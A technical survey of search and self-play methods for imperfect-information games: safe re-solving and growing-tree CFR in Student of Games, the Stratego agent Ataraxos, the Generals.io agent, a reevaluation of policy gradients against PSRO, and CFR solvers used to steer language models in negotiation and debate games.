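A real opponent does not announce their policy, so a program cannot be sure of the beliefs at the root of its search. It could assume that the opponent follows the policy it computed for them earlier, but Brown and colleagues show that an opponent can exploit this assumption. Suppose player 2 in the modified game has computed that player 1 plays rock with probability 0.4001, paper 0.3999 and scissors 0.2. Always playing paper is a best reply to that policy and gains 0.0001 per game. An opponent who expects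 this will play scissors and win 2 points every time.

Safe re-solving does not need that assumption. The program keeps only its own range from the earlier solution, along with the opponent's counterfactual value at each of the opponent's information states. It then solves the subgame with an extra choice at the start, known as a gadget. At each information state, the opponent may either take the value from the earlier solution and stop, or continue into the subgame.

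In the example, the opponent has chosen rock, paper or scissors, and each choice is worth 0 to them under the earlier solution. If player 2 re-solves to pure paper, an opponent who chose scissors continues and wins 2. To hold the opponent to 0 whichever action they chose, player 2 must play paper at least twice as often as scissors, rock at most twice as often as scissors, and paper no more often than rock. Only 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors meets all three conditions. More generally, an exact solution of this game is no more exploitable than the earlier policy if the payments for stopping are the opponent's best-response values against that policy.

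DeepStack, a 2017 poker program, combined these parts for no-limit hold'em. It used a belief-based value network and re-solved at every decision, a method called continual re-solving. According to Brown and colleagues, DeepStack learned its values from randomly generated belief states, which they compare to learning Go from boards with randomly placed stones. This required hand-made features and expert knowledge of which situations matter in poker. Six of the thirteen Student of Games authors had also worked on DeepStack.

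ReBeL, which Brown and colleagues developed at Facebook, replaced the random situations with self-play. Each search solves a small subgame, the result becomes a training example for the value network, and the next search starts from a position at the edge of that subgame. In a shortened form of hold'em, a network trained this way came as close to equilibrium as about 125 rounds of CFR on the full game, while a network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful. In full no-limit hold'em, ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading professional, by 0.165 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 0.069.

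During play, ReBeL picks a random iteration of CFR and assumes that both players follow that iteration's policies, instead of using a gadget. A single search may return a poor policy, but the average over many searches is close to an equilibrium. This guarantee holds only if ReBeL searches the same way in play as in training. Student of Games uses continual re-solving, so it can search much longer in play than it did in training, as AlphaZero does.

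### Growing-tree CFR

DeepStack and ReBeL search a tree whose depth is set in advance. That suits poker, where a few actions lead to the end of a betting round. In Go, with up to 361 legal moves at each turn, even a tree three moves deep has tens of millions of positions, and nearly all of them are irrelevant. AlphaZero grows its tree unevenly, adding positions mostly after moves that look good. Growing-tree CFR does the same for a tree of public states. It starts from the current public belief state and its immediate successors, and alternates two phases:

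1. **Regret update.** Run one or more rounds of CFR+ on the tree as it stands, with the network supplying counterfactual values at the edge.
2. **Expansion.** Draw a possible full situation, including hidden information, from the beliefs at the root. Play forward from it until the simulated game leaves the tree, and add the new public state.

The simulated moves come from an even mixture of two policies:

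$$\pi_{\text{select}} = \tfrac12\,\pi_{\text{PUCT}} + \tfrac12\,\pi_{\text{CFR}}.$$

The search chooses which positions to explore by mixing two policies. One is the selection rule from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which favours moves with high estimated values, moves to which the network assigns high probability and moves that the search has rarely tried. The other is CFR's current average policy. The mixture focuses the search on positions that matter for the equilibrium it is computing, but still allows it to find moves that CFR has undervalued.

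In chess and Go, each expansion of the search tree adds only the most promising new move, because an optimal policy needs only one good move in each position. In poker and Scotland Yard, it adds every possible move, because the best policy may have to choose randomly among several.

Schmid and colleagues write a search as SoG($s$, $c$), where $s$ is the total number of expansions and $c$ is the number per regret update. SoG(8000, 10) adds ten positions between updates and so makes 800 updates. SoG(10, 0.01), the poker setting, expands the tree only ten times but runs 100 rounds of CFR before each expansion, because poker needs accurate probabilities more than depth.

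Re-solving also had to change for Scotland Yard. In hold'em, everyone sees every bet, so the program's last search always contains the position it has to act in next, and DeepStack could read the values it needed from there. In Scotland Yard, one player moves in secret, and the current public state may be missing from the last search tree. Student of Games therefore re-solves from the closest earlier public state in that tree and adds new positions only below the current state. Like DeepStack, it averages the opponent's beliefs from the gadget with those from the previous search, because this played better in practice.

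### The network and sound self-play

A single network takes the public state and both players' ranges as input. It outputs a counterfactual value for each information state of both players, and a policy that suggests moves for each information state of the player to move. The network uses AlphaZero's architecture for chess and Go, and a plain six-layer architecture for poker and Scotland Yard.

The agent trains by playing itself, and re-solves at every move so that its separate searches fit together. Without this, one search could compute part of one equilibrium and the next search part of another, and the network would learn values that belong to neither. Self-play produces two kinds of training data:

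- **Queries.** Every search asks the network about many public belief states, most of which never come up in the game. A separate process picks some of them and solves each with its own run of growing-tree CFR, and the network learns the resulting values. These runs produce queries of their own, and a fraction of those join the waiting list.
- **Games.** At each position that the game does reach, the network learns to predict the policy that the search returned. The result of the game can also serve as a value target.

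Student of Games uses the queries because CFR relies on values at positions that good players avoid. If the network is wrong about a bad move, the search may start to choose it.

The chess, poker and Scotland Yard agents relied on queries for their values, whereas the Go agent with the best reported results learned its values from game outcomes alone. Schmid and colleagues also trained a Go agent with recursive queries. With 16,000 simulations, it finished 1,406 Elo points behind AlphaZero, compared with 1,169 for the version trained on game outcomes. The comparison is rough because the two agents played in separate tournaments, but it suggests that solving queries wasn't worth the extra computation in Go.

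### The two guarantees

Under the first theorem, after $T$ iterations of growing-tree CFR in a single search, the average policy is close to an equilibrium of the subgame. Part of the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the rest comes from the network's errors at the edge of the tree, which more searching does not remove. The theorem requires that the search never deletes a public state from its tree, since repeatedly removing and restoring states could stop regret from shrinking.

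The second theorem covers a whole game with one initial search and $D$ re-solving steps. The exploitability of the resulting policy is at most

$$(5D+2)\Big(F\varepsilon + NU\sqrt{\tfrac{A}{T}}\Big).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the network's error, $F$ limits the number of positions at the edge of the tree, and $N$ limits the number of information states inside it. $A$ is the largest number of actions at any information state, and $U$ is the largest difference in counterfactual value between any two policies. The tree must again keep all its positions, and every search must run for $T$ iterations. If the network is exact, enough computation brings the policy as close to equilibrium as desired.

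The definition of $\varepsilon$ improves on DeepStack's, which measured the distance from exact equilibrium values. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies shows heads 50.1% of the time. Player 2's best reply is always tails, which makes player 1's heads worth −1 and tails worth 1. A network that returns 0 for both has an error of 2 by DeepStack's measure. But those values are correct if player 2 replies uniformly at random, which is only 0.002 worse than the best reply. Student of Games measures a network against any nearly optimal policy, so this network counts as almost perfect.

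The bounds show that the method is sound, but they don't predict its strength in large games. With 20 re-solving steps, the bracket is multiplied by 102, and $N$ is also large. The bound on a search's policy after a finite time requires the search to add every legal move, which the chess and Go agents don't do. In poker, the agent considers just a few bet sizes, so the guarantee applies only to that simplified game.

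### Exploitability in small games

Schmid and colleagues measured exploitability exactly in Leduc poker and on a small Scotland Yard map with two detectives and five rounds. An agent that searches doesn't have a fixed policy, because what it does at one position can depend on random events in earlier searches. They therefore ran the search at every public state from the start of the game to the end, combined the results into one policy, and repeated this with 50 random seeds.

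Exploitability fell quickly as the network trained, and also when the same network was given more simulations at test time. Both effects agree with the first theorem, in which training lowers $\varepsilon$ and searching raises $T$. The second effect gives Student of Games a practical advantage over agents without search, whose policies are fixed once training ends. The networks for each game came from a single training run, so the 50 seeds measure variation in the search but not in the training.

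### Results in the four large games

In two-player no-limit hold'em, Student of Games played 3.1 million hands against Slumbot, the strongest openly available program, and won an average of 7 ± 3 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The paper's main text describes the ±3 as a 95% confidence interval, but its table describes it as one standard error. If the table is right, the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 13 thousandths, which is still entirely above zero.

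Earlier agents had beaten Slumbot by more. The same table gives 45 ± 5 for ReBeL and 176 ± 44 for Supremus, an improved DeepStack. These figures come from separate papers, so the conditions may differ, but they give no evidence that a general algorithm plays better poker than a specialised one. Student of Games also won by 434 ± 9 against a program designed to exploit weaknesses, which had beaten a 2016 version of Slumbot by 522. That program used a simple poker heuristic and could only fold or call, so it would miss subtler weaknesses.

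In Scotland Yard, one player is Mr. X and the other controls detectives who have 24 rounds to catch him on a map of London. The detectives see which kind of transport he takes on each move but learn his location only in certain rounds. The strongest earlier program, PimBot, guesses where Mr. X could be and searches from those locations. Student of Games won 55% of its games against PimBot, although it used only 400 simulations per move and PimBot used 10 million. With 2,000 games per setting, the margin of error is about two percentage points. PimBot did no better with 10 million simulations than with 1 million, so more computing power would probably not have closed the gap.

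In chess and Go, each agent played 200 games against every other agent. The Elo ratings in the tables are relative to the weakest program listed. The chess opponent is Stockfish 8, an old version of the standard chess engine.

| Chess agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 60,000 simulations | 592 |
| Stockfish, 16 threads, 4 seconds | 530 |
| AlphaZero, 8,000 simulations | 455 |
| Student of Games, 60,000 simulations | 420 |
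| Stockfish, 4 threads, 1 second | 382 |
| Student of Games, 8,000 simulations | 268 |
| Stockfish, 1 thread, 0.1 seconds | 0 |

| Go agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 16,000 simulations | 3,139 |
| AlphaZero, 8,000 simulations | 2,875 |
| Student of Games, 16,000 simulations | 1,970 |
| Student of Games, 8,000 simulations | 1,902 |
| Pachi, 100,000 simulations | 869 |
| GnuGo, highest level | 0 |

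In Go, Student of Games was rated 1,101 points above Pachi, an open-source program. It won 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero, using 16,000 simulations to AlphaZero's 8,000. Schmid and colleagues estimate that it plays at the level of a top amateur, possibly a professional, but it did not play any humans. The gap to AlphaZero is much smaller in chess, where the ratings imply that Student of Games would score about 27% against it if both used 60,000 simulations.

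### The price of generality

Schmid and colleagues attribute the gap to CFR being less efficient than AlphaZero's search when nothing is hidden. An AlphaZero simulation updates only the positions along one path down the tree, whereas a regret update visits the whole tree, so the total work grows with the square of the number of iterations. That is why the strongest chess and Go settings make only one update for every ten expansions. Student of Games also starts each search from scratch, whereas AlphaZero reuses statistics from its last one. In Go, doubling the simulations from 8,000 to 16,000 added 68 points for Student of Games and 264 for AlphaZero.

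Schmid and colleagues used about as much computation to train Student of Games as they did for their AlphaZero baseline, for which they ran 3,500 self-play processes at once, each on its own TPU v4, a Google machine-learning chip. They list the amount of computation as a limitation and leave open whether less would be enough.

They also simplified poker, which allows up to 20,000 different actions at a turn. The supplement describes an agent that can fold, call or make one size of raise. The program picks that size at random for each hand, between half the pot and the whole pot. The main text instead gives the agent four or five actions. Either way, the agent has to respond to bets it would never make itself.

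The most serious limit is that the network's input must include a separate probability for every information state consistent with public play. Chess and Go have one such state per player, Scotland Yard has 199 possible locations for Mr. X, and hold'em has 1,326 possible hands per player. Storing one probability for every possible Stratego setup would take more than $10^{21}$ terabytes, so the method cannot play that game as it stands. Schmid and colleagues suggested that a model could instead generate a sample of likely situations for the search to use.

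### Search without listing every state

*Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (2023) later kept re-solving but applied it to an agent trained without search. The method reconstructs the public belief state from the agent's policy network, then re-solves with a gadget. It still has to generate every history consistent with the public information.

Even that is impossible in Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares that their own pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. The set of positions that a safe search would have to consider can reach $10^{18}$, compared with about 1.6 million pairs of hands in hold'em. It is so large because it includes positions that a player knows to be false but that affect what the opponent might think the player believes. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*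 (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) introduces Obscuro, a program that discards any position if it can infer that the opponent knows it has ruled that position out. Obscuro lists the positions consistent with its own observations, usually a million at most, and builds its search from a few hundred of them.

Obscuro's search is a modified growing-tree CFR. During expansion, only one player tries exploratory moves while the other follows the current solution, because a position that neither player would choose to reach cannot affect the equilibrium. Obscuro takes its evaluations from Stockfish, which assumes that both players see the whole board, instead of training a belief-based network.

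Obscuro beat the top-ranked human 16–4 on ordinary consumer hardware. In tests of how much of its strength came from Student of Games, a version with the original two-sided expansion and none of the other new techniques scored 72.6% against the best earlier program, which used a different search. The full version scored 85.1%. One-sided expansion alone added little, scoring 53.3% against the two-sided version over 10,000 games. These shortcuts give up the guarantee, because a discarded position could in theory matter to the right decision.

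Researchers have since built the generative model that Schmid and colleagues proposed. Ataraxos, the Stratego agent from Sokota and colleagues, has a network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from the play so far. Before each move, the agent samples several possible arrangements of those pieces, plays the candidate moves forward under each, and uses the results to adjust its policy once, for that decision only. It does this without computing a public belief state or solving a subgame. With this search, Ataraxos beat the most decorated human Stratego player in a 20-game series.

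Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, reintroduced the gadget without listing any states. A small temporary network represents the opponent's choice between stopping and continuing. A second model generates move sequences that could have led to the current position, and the agent then uses DeepNash's learning rule to train on games that start from these samples. In small versions of Goofspiel, Battleship and Leduc poker, this made weak policies much less exploitable, but it made the strongest policies in Goofspiel and Leduc slightly worse. The researchers attributed the decline to sampling noise and searches that stopped too early. In a larger Battleship game, agents using this kind of search won more than 80% of games against agents without it.

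Martin Schmid has also worked on an agent that learns much more simply than Student of Games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a network trained to play an online strategy game with hidden information. It learned by plain policy-gradient self-play, with rewards based only on winning or losing. Training took seven days on four graphics processors, and the agent beat the game's two strongest human players.

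## How simpler methods compare

Plain self-play was enough to beat the best human players of Generals.io, which raises the question of how much of the performance of DeepMind's agents came from their game-theoretic methods. PSRO, neural fictitious self-play and the neural versions of CFR exist because ordinary reinforcement learning tends to cycle when information is hidden. Papers on such methods often include an ordinary policy-gradient learner as a baseline. It usually loses, but that result is only informative if the baseline was properly tuned.

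### The 2025 reevaluation

In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) test their hypothesis that well-tuned generic policy-gradient methods match or beat neural methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. The best-known generic method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy and adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is.

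The comparison required computing exact exploitability in games thousands of times larger than Leduc poker. Rudolph and colleagues argue that success in tiny games depends on getting the probabilities exactly right at a few positions that training visits repeatedly, whereas an agent in a large game has to play well at positions it has never seen. OpenSpiel ran out of memory computing best responses in all five games they chose, so they wrote code that does it in under two minutes.

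Phantom tic-tac-toe is tic-tac-toe in which neither player sees the other's marks. Dark hex is Hex on a 3 by 3 board with the opponent's moves hidden in the same way. One player tries to connect the top and bottom edges, and the other tries to connect the left and right. In both games, a player who picks an occupied cell chooses again under the classical rules but loses the turn in the "abrupt" versions. In Liar's Dice, each player rolls two five-sided dice in secret, and the players take turns raising a claim about all four dice until one calls the other a liar.

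| Game | Information states | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Dark hex | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Abrupt dark hex | 27.3 million | 0.38 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.55 |

A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

Rudolph and colleagues gave seven algorithms the same network size and 10 million steps of play. For each algorithm in each game, they drew 50 random settings, mostly between an eighth and eight times the default values, and trained each with three random seeds. They then retrained the five best settings with ten new seeds, so that a lucky tuning run could not inflate the final result. The 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 evaluation runs took more than 345,000 processor-hours.

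| Algorithm | Approach | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, phasic policy gradient (PPG), magnetic mirror descent (MMD) | generic policy gradients | lowest, and roughly level with one another |
| Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) | DeepNash's learning rule | matched the generic methods in a few cases, usually worse |
| Neural fictitious self-play | best responses to an average policy | matched them in a few cases, usually worse |
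| PSRO | best responses to a mixture of past policies | poor in three games, occasional success in dark hex |
| ESCHER | neural version of CFR | uncompetitive in all five games |

Matches between the trained agents gave a similar order. PSRO probably succeeded in dark hex because the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins, so one good best response is enough. The other three board games involve no dice or cards, so two deterministic players would always produce a win, a loss or a draw. Their values are fractional, so at least one player has to randomise, which is harder for a population of a few mostly deterministic policies.

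The method with the lowest exploitability can still be far from equilibrium. When Rudolph and colleagues checked their MMD code, it reached an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark hex. Tabular CFR reached about 0.001 or below in both games after 512 passes through each. Where a game fits in memory, CFR is still far better than any of the seven. Fictitious play with exact best responses still had an exploitability between 0.10 and 0.29 after 512 rounds in the three board games that need randomisation, so neural networks are not the only reason it is slow.

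### Why regularisation may do the same work

MMD makes the connection between the two camps easiest to see. Let $q(a)$ be the estimated value of action $a$, $\rho$ a fixed reference policy, $\eta$ the strength of regularisation (as in R-NaD) and $\delta$ the step size. The next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) \;-\; \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) \;-\; \frac{1}{\delta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

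The three terms reward good actions, penalise distance from the reference, and penalise distance from the current policy. PPO has a rougher version of each. If $\rho$ is uniform, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)$ equals a constant minus the entropy of $\pi$, so the second term is an entropy bonus. PPO's clipping, like the third term, discourages large changes from the current policy.

Matching pennies shows what the bonus does to cycling. Measure each player's distance from the 50–50 equilibrium by the log-odds of heads. Close to equilibrium, one simultaneous update by both players multiplies their combined distance by

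$$\frac{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}{1+\eta\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and no regularisation, the distance grows by 64% over 100 updates as the learners spiral outward. With $\eta = 0.01$ it still grows, by 49%. With $\eta = 0.2$ it shrinks by 77%, and the learners settle without a population of old opponents or an average over past policies.

Rudolph and colleagues found similar numbers when they plotted exploitability against the size of the entropy bonus. The coefficients that did best on average were between 0.05 and 0.2. The defaults in seven popular libraries, including OpenSpiel, are between 0 and 0.01, which suits single-agent problems. A researcher who ran PPO as a baseline with those defaults could easily conclude that policy gradients don't work in such games.

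The bonus pulls the learners away from the true equilibrium and towards the reference. In the earlier game, the row player receives 1 if both choose A, 4 if both choose B and −2 otherwise, and in equilibrium both choose A two thirds of the time. With a uniform reference and $\eta = 1$, learning settles with the row player choosing A 57% of the time and the column player 70%, and NashConv is 0.38. With $\eta = 0.1$, the figures are 66% and 67%, and NashConv is 0.05. R-NaD removes the error by moving the reference. A simpler option is to shrink $\eta$ during training, but the step size then has to shrink too, or the learners spiral outwards again.

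R-NaD, DeepNash's algorithm, is an unusual regularised policy-gradient method, so it belongs to the same family as the methods that did best in the reevaluation. The reevaluation is therefore much stronger evidence against populations, averaged policies and sampled regrets than against the idea behind DeepNash.

### Tuning, and what PSRO is for

Rudolph and colleagues expected the specialised methods to lose, and they did all the tuning themselves. They acknowledge that this calls for scrutiny, and they published their settings and code. They favoured the generic methods in one respect, raising their default entropy coefficient to 0.05, following earlier work on MMD. The other algorithms mostly kept the defaults from their original code, several of which were chosen for Leduc poker. The team did not vary categorical choices, such as which reinforcement-learning algorithm PSRO uses as its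 oracle. Preliminary runs suggested that all the methods were still improving at 10 million steps.

PSRO did worse in a second test with 20 times as many training games per oracle. In abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe, the exploitability reached by the best tenth of settings rose from 0.80 to 0.93, and at least half the settings stayed at or near 1, where a perfect opponent wins every game. But a game lasts at least five moves, so the longest oracle runs, at 160,000 games, each used at least 800,000 of the 10 million steps, which left time for only a handful of rounds.

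PSRO does much better when its oracles are exact. Using exact best responses, a new meta-strategy solver described in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) brought exploitability below 0.001 in three-player Kuhn poker within 100 rounds. In larger games, PSRO is probably limited more by the computation that good oracles require than by its population-based approach.

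Separate tests mostly agree that PSRO has no clear advantage as a way to train a single strong agent, though these tests have tuning problems of their own. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PSRO and independent PPO learners both produced policies that were easy to exploit. A PPO opponent trained against each finished policy beat PSRO's in 97% of games from one side and 88% from the other, and independent PPO's in 96% and 91%. *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026) uses a three-round takeover auction small enough to solve exactly. PPG reached an exploitability of 0.0007, PPO was competitive but varied with the random seed, and a simpler deep policy gradient stalled near 0.37. Neural fictitious self-play had only fallen from 1.83 to 1.16 when the budget ran out.

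That auction test, though, scored an average of the late policies, not the last one. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), a study of related auctions, gives the usual reason for averaging, which is that only the average converges. Both games are small enough to write the network's probabilities into a table and average them exactly, but Stratego is too large for this. The second study also tuned the learning rates of its policy gradients but left neural fictitious self-play and a neural version of CFR at recommended settings, so it has the same kind of imbalance as the larger comparison.

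*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a policy gradient variant with more than 15% lower exploitability than PPO, PPG and MMD, for about 5% more computation. The baselines used a library's default values for their method-specific settings, so some of the gap may come from differences in tuning.

Another defence of PSRO is that it was meant for more than two-player zero-sum games. Its payoff table lets researchers study how whole strategies interact, feeds ranking methods such as α-Rank, and works with solvers for general-sum games. This defence holds, because the hypothesis covers only two-player zero-sum games and the experiments provide no evidence about others. PSRO can also do better than policy gradients in two-player zero-sum games. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) compares methods on games where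 a player picks a number from a continuous range. In one of these, the Glicksberg–Gross game, PSRO came closer to equilibrium than the paper's new policy gradient method. PSRO can add a distribution to its mixture in every round, whereas the policy gradient method had a fixed number of them.

The reevaluation also tested only the original PSRO, and Rudolph and colleagues concede that any of its dozens of variants might do better. Zhang and colleagues tested Global PSRO, one of the strongest variants, on OpenSpiel games no larger than 13-card Goofspiel, so there is no direct comparison on the five benchmarks.

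Those benchmarks can also fairly be criticized as too small. All five are tiny compared with Stratego, and four are closely related to one another. Work on agents for much larger games has addressed this criticism.

### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the reevaluation, described their Stratego agent Ataraxos in a November 2025 preprint. Ataraxos trains its neural networks with the MMD update above, combined with PPO's clipping. One network chooses the setup and another chooses the moves, and both learn only through self-play.

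The reference policy for moves picks a piece at random and then one of its legal moves at random. Its weight $\eta$ starts at 0.05 and falls slowly to about 0.002 after about 42,000 training iterations. The learning rate stays at its maximum for roughly the first 2,300 iterations and then drops to a twentieth of the maximum. Sokota and colleagues compare the regularisation to an energy reserve. If it runs down too fast, the agent improves quickly but loses its randomness. It then stops learning and is often easy to exploit. If it runs down too slowly, the agent stays weak. In tests with three seeds each, removing either schedule materially changed how well the agent played.

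According to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026), Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer in July 2025, and *Nature* published the work in its 1 October 2026 issue. Niemeijer has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. The series ran over three weeks, with a bonus for each win or draw. Niemeijer knew that his opponent's strategy was fixed, so he could look for a weakness and keep exploiting it. The former world champion Vincent de Boer considered this a large handicap for the machine, according to the Ataraxos project page. The match was a much harder test than DeepNash's 50 online games against people who didn't know they were facing a program.

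| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | about 5.5 billion | about 160 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | about 50 billion |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 H100 graphics processors for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | \$3.0–4.5 million | under \$8,000 |
| Demonstration games at a world championship | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

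DeepNash lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met at that championship, including Niemeijer. The two programs have never played each other. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match and offered to build whatever was needed, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer runs. The cost estimate for DeepNash also depends on one creator's memory of how long training took.

Even with those gaps, the difference in strength and cost is too large for the choice of opponents to explain. The cause is harder to identify, because Ataraxos has a different network design, a simulator that runs entirely on graphics processors, and a filter that trains only on moves that turned out much better or worse than expected. The filter alone made each training iteration about 2.5 times as fast. Since both agents learn by regularised self-play, their results don't settle whether a moving reference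 is better or worse than a fixed one with a shrinking weight.

Sokota and colleagues also applied the recipe outside two-player zero-sum games. It set new records in the cooperative card game Hanabi and beat the best earlier programs at *dou dizhu*, in which two players team up against a third. These results weaken the argument that policy gradients work well only in head-to-head contests. But teammates in both games have identical goals, so neither game tests the recipe on bargaining or other mixed-motive games, where PSRO's solvers are most useful.

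### Generals.io

Ataraxos comes from the same group as the hypothesis, while the Generals.io agent is mostly the work of researchers in Prague. Straka and colleagues describe training for large games as two loops. An inner loop trains a policy against a pool of opponents, and an outer loop decides which policies go into the pool. The outer loop distinguishes PSRO, fictitious play and the league of agents that DeepMind built for StarCraft II. In plain self-play, the pool contains only the current policy.

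In Generals.io, two players expand across a map of up to 23 by 23 cells and try to capture each other's base. Each player sees only their own cells and the ones next to them, plus both sides' total land and army. Both players move simultaneously every half second. The agent learned with PPO and an entropy bonus that shrank over time. It trained for seven days on four graphics processors, starting with the two bases close together because an untrained policy almost never finds a distant one.

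Over two months on the public ladder, the agent was first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, 189–67, and shimatetsu 32–18. The result against shimatetsu is less conclusive, since a player of equal strength would do that well about 3% of the time. The agent also beat an earlier one from Straka and Schmid 22–1, with its only loss caused by a connection failure. The earlier agent was trained using human games, extra rewards for intermediate goals and a population of three models.

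That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the population, because the new agent also had a different network and a far faster simulator. The result shows that a population wasn't necessary for superhuman play in Generals.io. We don't know whether one would have helped, because nobody trained a PSRO agent for the game with the same resources.

Straka and colleagues play with a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand iterations instead of the latest version. From 4,000 iterations on, the average was stronger at every checkpoint of three large runs, by 65 Elo points on average and 32 at the end. They suspect that it retains responses to opponents that self-play no longer produces. Averaging parameters is not the same as averaging policies, but it adds almost no computation.

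### What the simpler agents still use

Exploitability is still useful. Wins between agents can form cycles, so Rudolph and colleagues could rank their seven algorithms with confidence only because they had exact exploitability values. Straka and colleagues and the Ataraxos team report no exploitability figures for their full games. Their evidence against hidden weaknesses is that strong, motivated people found none big enough to win overall, although Mithraaaa still won about a quarter of the games.

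When exact values cannot be computed, researchers still train an opponent to exploit the finished policy. In the fighting game of *FootsiesGym* (2026), PPO performed about the same with and without a schedule for its entropy bonus. Matches against simple scripted opponents were a weak test of robustness, so the researchers also trained a PPO exploiter against each policy.

Search also remains useful, though in a much simpler form than in Student of Games. In each search, Ataraxos plays out 1,000 continuations of 40 moves, sampling the opponent's hidden pieces from its belief network. It then adjusts its policy by applying the MMD formula once, with $\eta = 0.002$ and $1/\delta = 0.02$. If the policy network and the reference policy give two moves equal probability, and one wins one percentage point more often in the search, the new policy plays that move 71% of the time. The whole process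 takes about 1.3 seconds on one graphics processor.

Search raised Ataraxos's rating from 2,095 to 2,218, equivalent to winning about 67% of games against the version without it. When Sokota and colleagues replaced the belief network with guesses based on random play, the rating was 2,148, so modelling the hidden pieces accounts for perhaps half of the gain, although the margins of error overlap. When they removed the penalty for departing from the network's policy, the rating fell to 1,733, far below the rating without search. The playouts assume that the opponent moves as Ataraxos would, so an unrestrained search exploits habits that real opponents don't have. Student of Games guards against the same mistake with safe re-solving, which uses a gadget game and is backed by a proof, whereas Ataraxos has only the penalty, which needs little enough computation to use in Stratego.

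How much search matters depends on the game. In Barrage Stratego, the network without search won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players, though it beat Niemeijer, who ranked first, by only 26–21 with 3 draws. With search, it beat him 31–14 with 5 draws. In two-player hold'em, *BluffJAX* (2026) compares ReBeL, which searches, with agents that combine PPO and neural fictitious self-play. Those agents usually failed to break even against ReBeL, despite training on twice as many samples. They don't use plain policy gradients, so this result doesn't contradict the reevaluation, but it suggests that the older, more exact kind of search is still worth the extra computation in poker, where a program can list every possible hand.

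Sokota and colleagues acknowledge that extra computing time can improve a move only so far, because their search imitates a single training update. To get past this limit, they suggest borrowing from the search used in Obscuro, the Fog of War chess program.

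## Use with language-model agents

Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent learned their games from scratch by playing them. A large language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about games, including rules, strategy advice and published solutions, but training it to predict text does not particularly encourage play that is hard to exploit. Since 2024, researchers, many of them at Google DeepMind, have combined language models with the older game-theory tools. A solver can choose what kind of message the model should write next, and a model can write the policies that PSRO collects or rewrite the solver's code. Other groups use equilibrium theory to test or train language models without using DeepMind's code.

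### A conversation as a game tree

Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, turned conversations into games that OpenSpiel can solve. CFR needs a finite tree, but a language model can write any number of different messages. They got round this by making each action an instruction to the model instead of a message. A conversation then goes as follows:

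1. The player to move picks an instruction from a short list, such as "use a calm tone".
2. The language model receives the instruction, the conversation so far and the player's private information, and writes a message. Its output is partly random, so this counts as a chance move with a fixed number of sampled messages as outcomes.
3. The message joins a public thread, and the other player moves.
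4. The conversation ends at a limit on messages, or when a language model judges that it is over, for instance because the players have struck a deal.
5. Another language model reads the thread and assigns each player a payoff.

A player's information state consists of the thread, their private information and the instructions they have chosen so far. The opponent's instructions are hidden, although the tone of a message may reveal them.

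"States as Strings as Strategies" describes three kinds of game for language models. In meeting scheduling, each player has private values for the days of the week, the action is the day to propose, and both get zero if they don't agree. In fruit trading, each player has a basket of fruit and private values for each type, the action is the tone of the player's message, and the payoff is the change in the basket's value. In debate, the action is one of Aristotle's modes of persuasion (logic, authority or emotion), and a language model scores the result 0 or 1.

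OpenSpiel's CFR solver runs on the game tree and returns a probability for each instruction at each information state. The program then samples an instruction according to those probabilities and adds it to the prompt, which steers the model without changing its parameters.

The trees grow quickly. With four tones, two messages from each player and one sampled message per instruction, the program must generate 340 messages and score 256 finished conversations. With two samples per instruction, it must generate 4,680 and score 4,096. Gemp and colleagues list this growth as a limitation and call for more scalable algorithms. They used plain CFR on small trees, but growing-tree CFR, which expands mainly the promising parts of a tree, would be a natural candidate for larger ones.

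### What the steering gained

The baseline was the same language model with the uninformative instruction "any". Gemp and colleagues measured how much a player would gain by switching to the solver's policy when both players used the baseline, and how much players would gain by switching away from the solver's policy when both used it (NashConv). The table gives averages over 200 generated games.

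| Game | Gain from adopting the solver's policy | NashConv of the solver's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Meeting scheduling | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Fruit trading | 0.038 | 0.009 |

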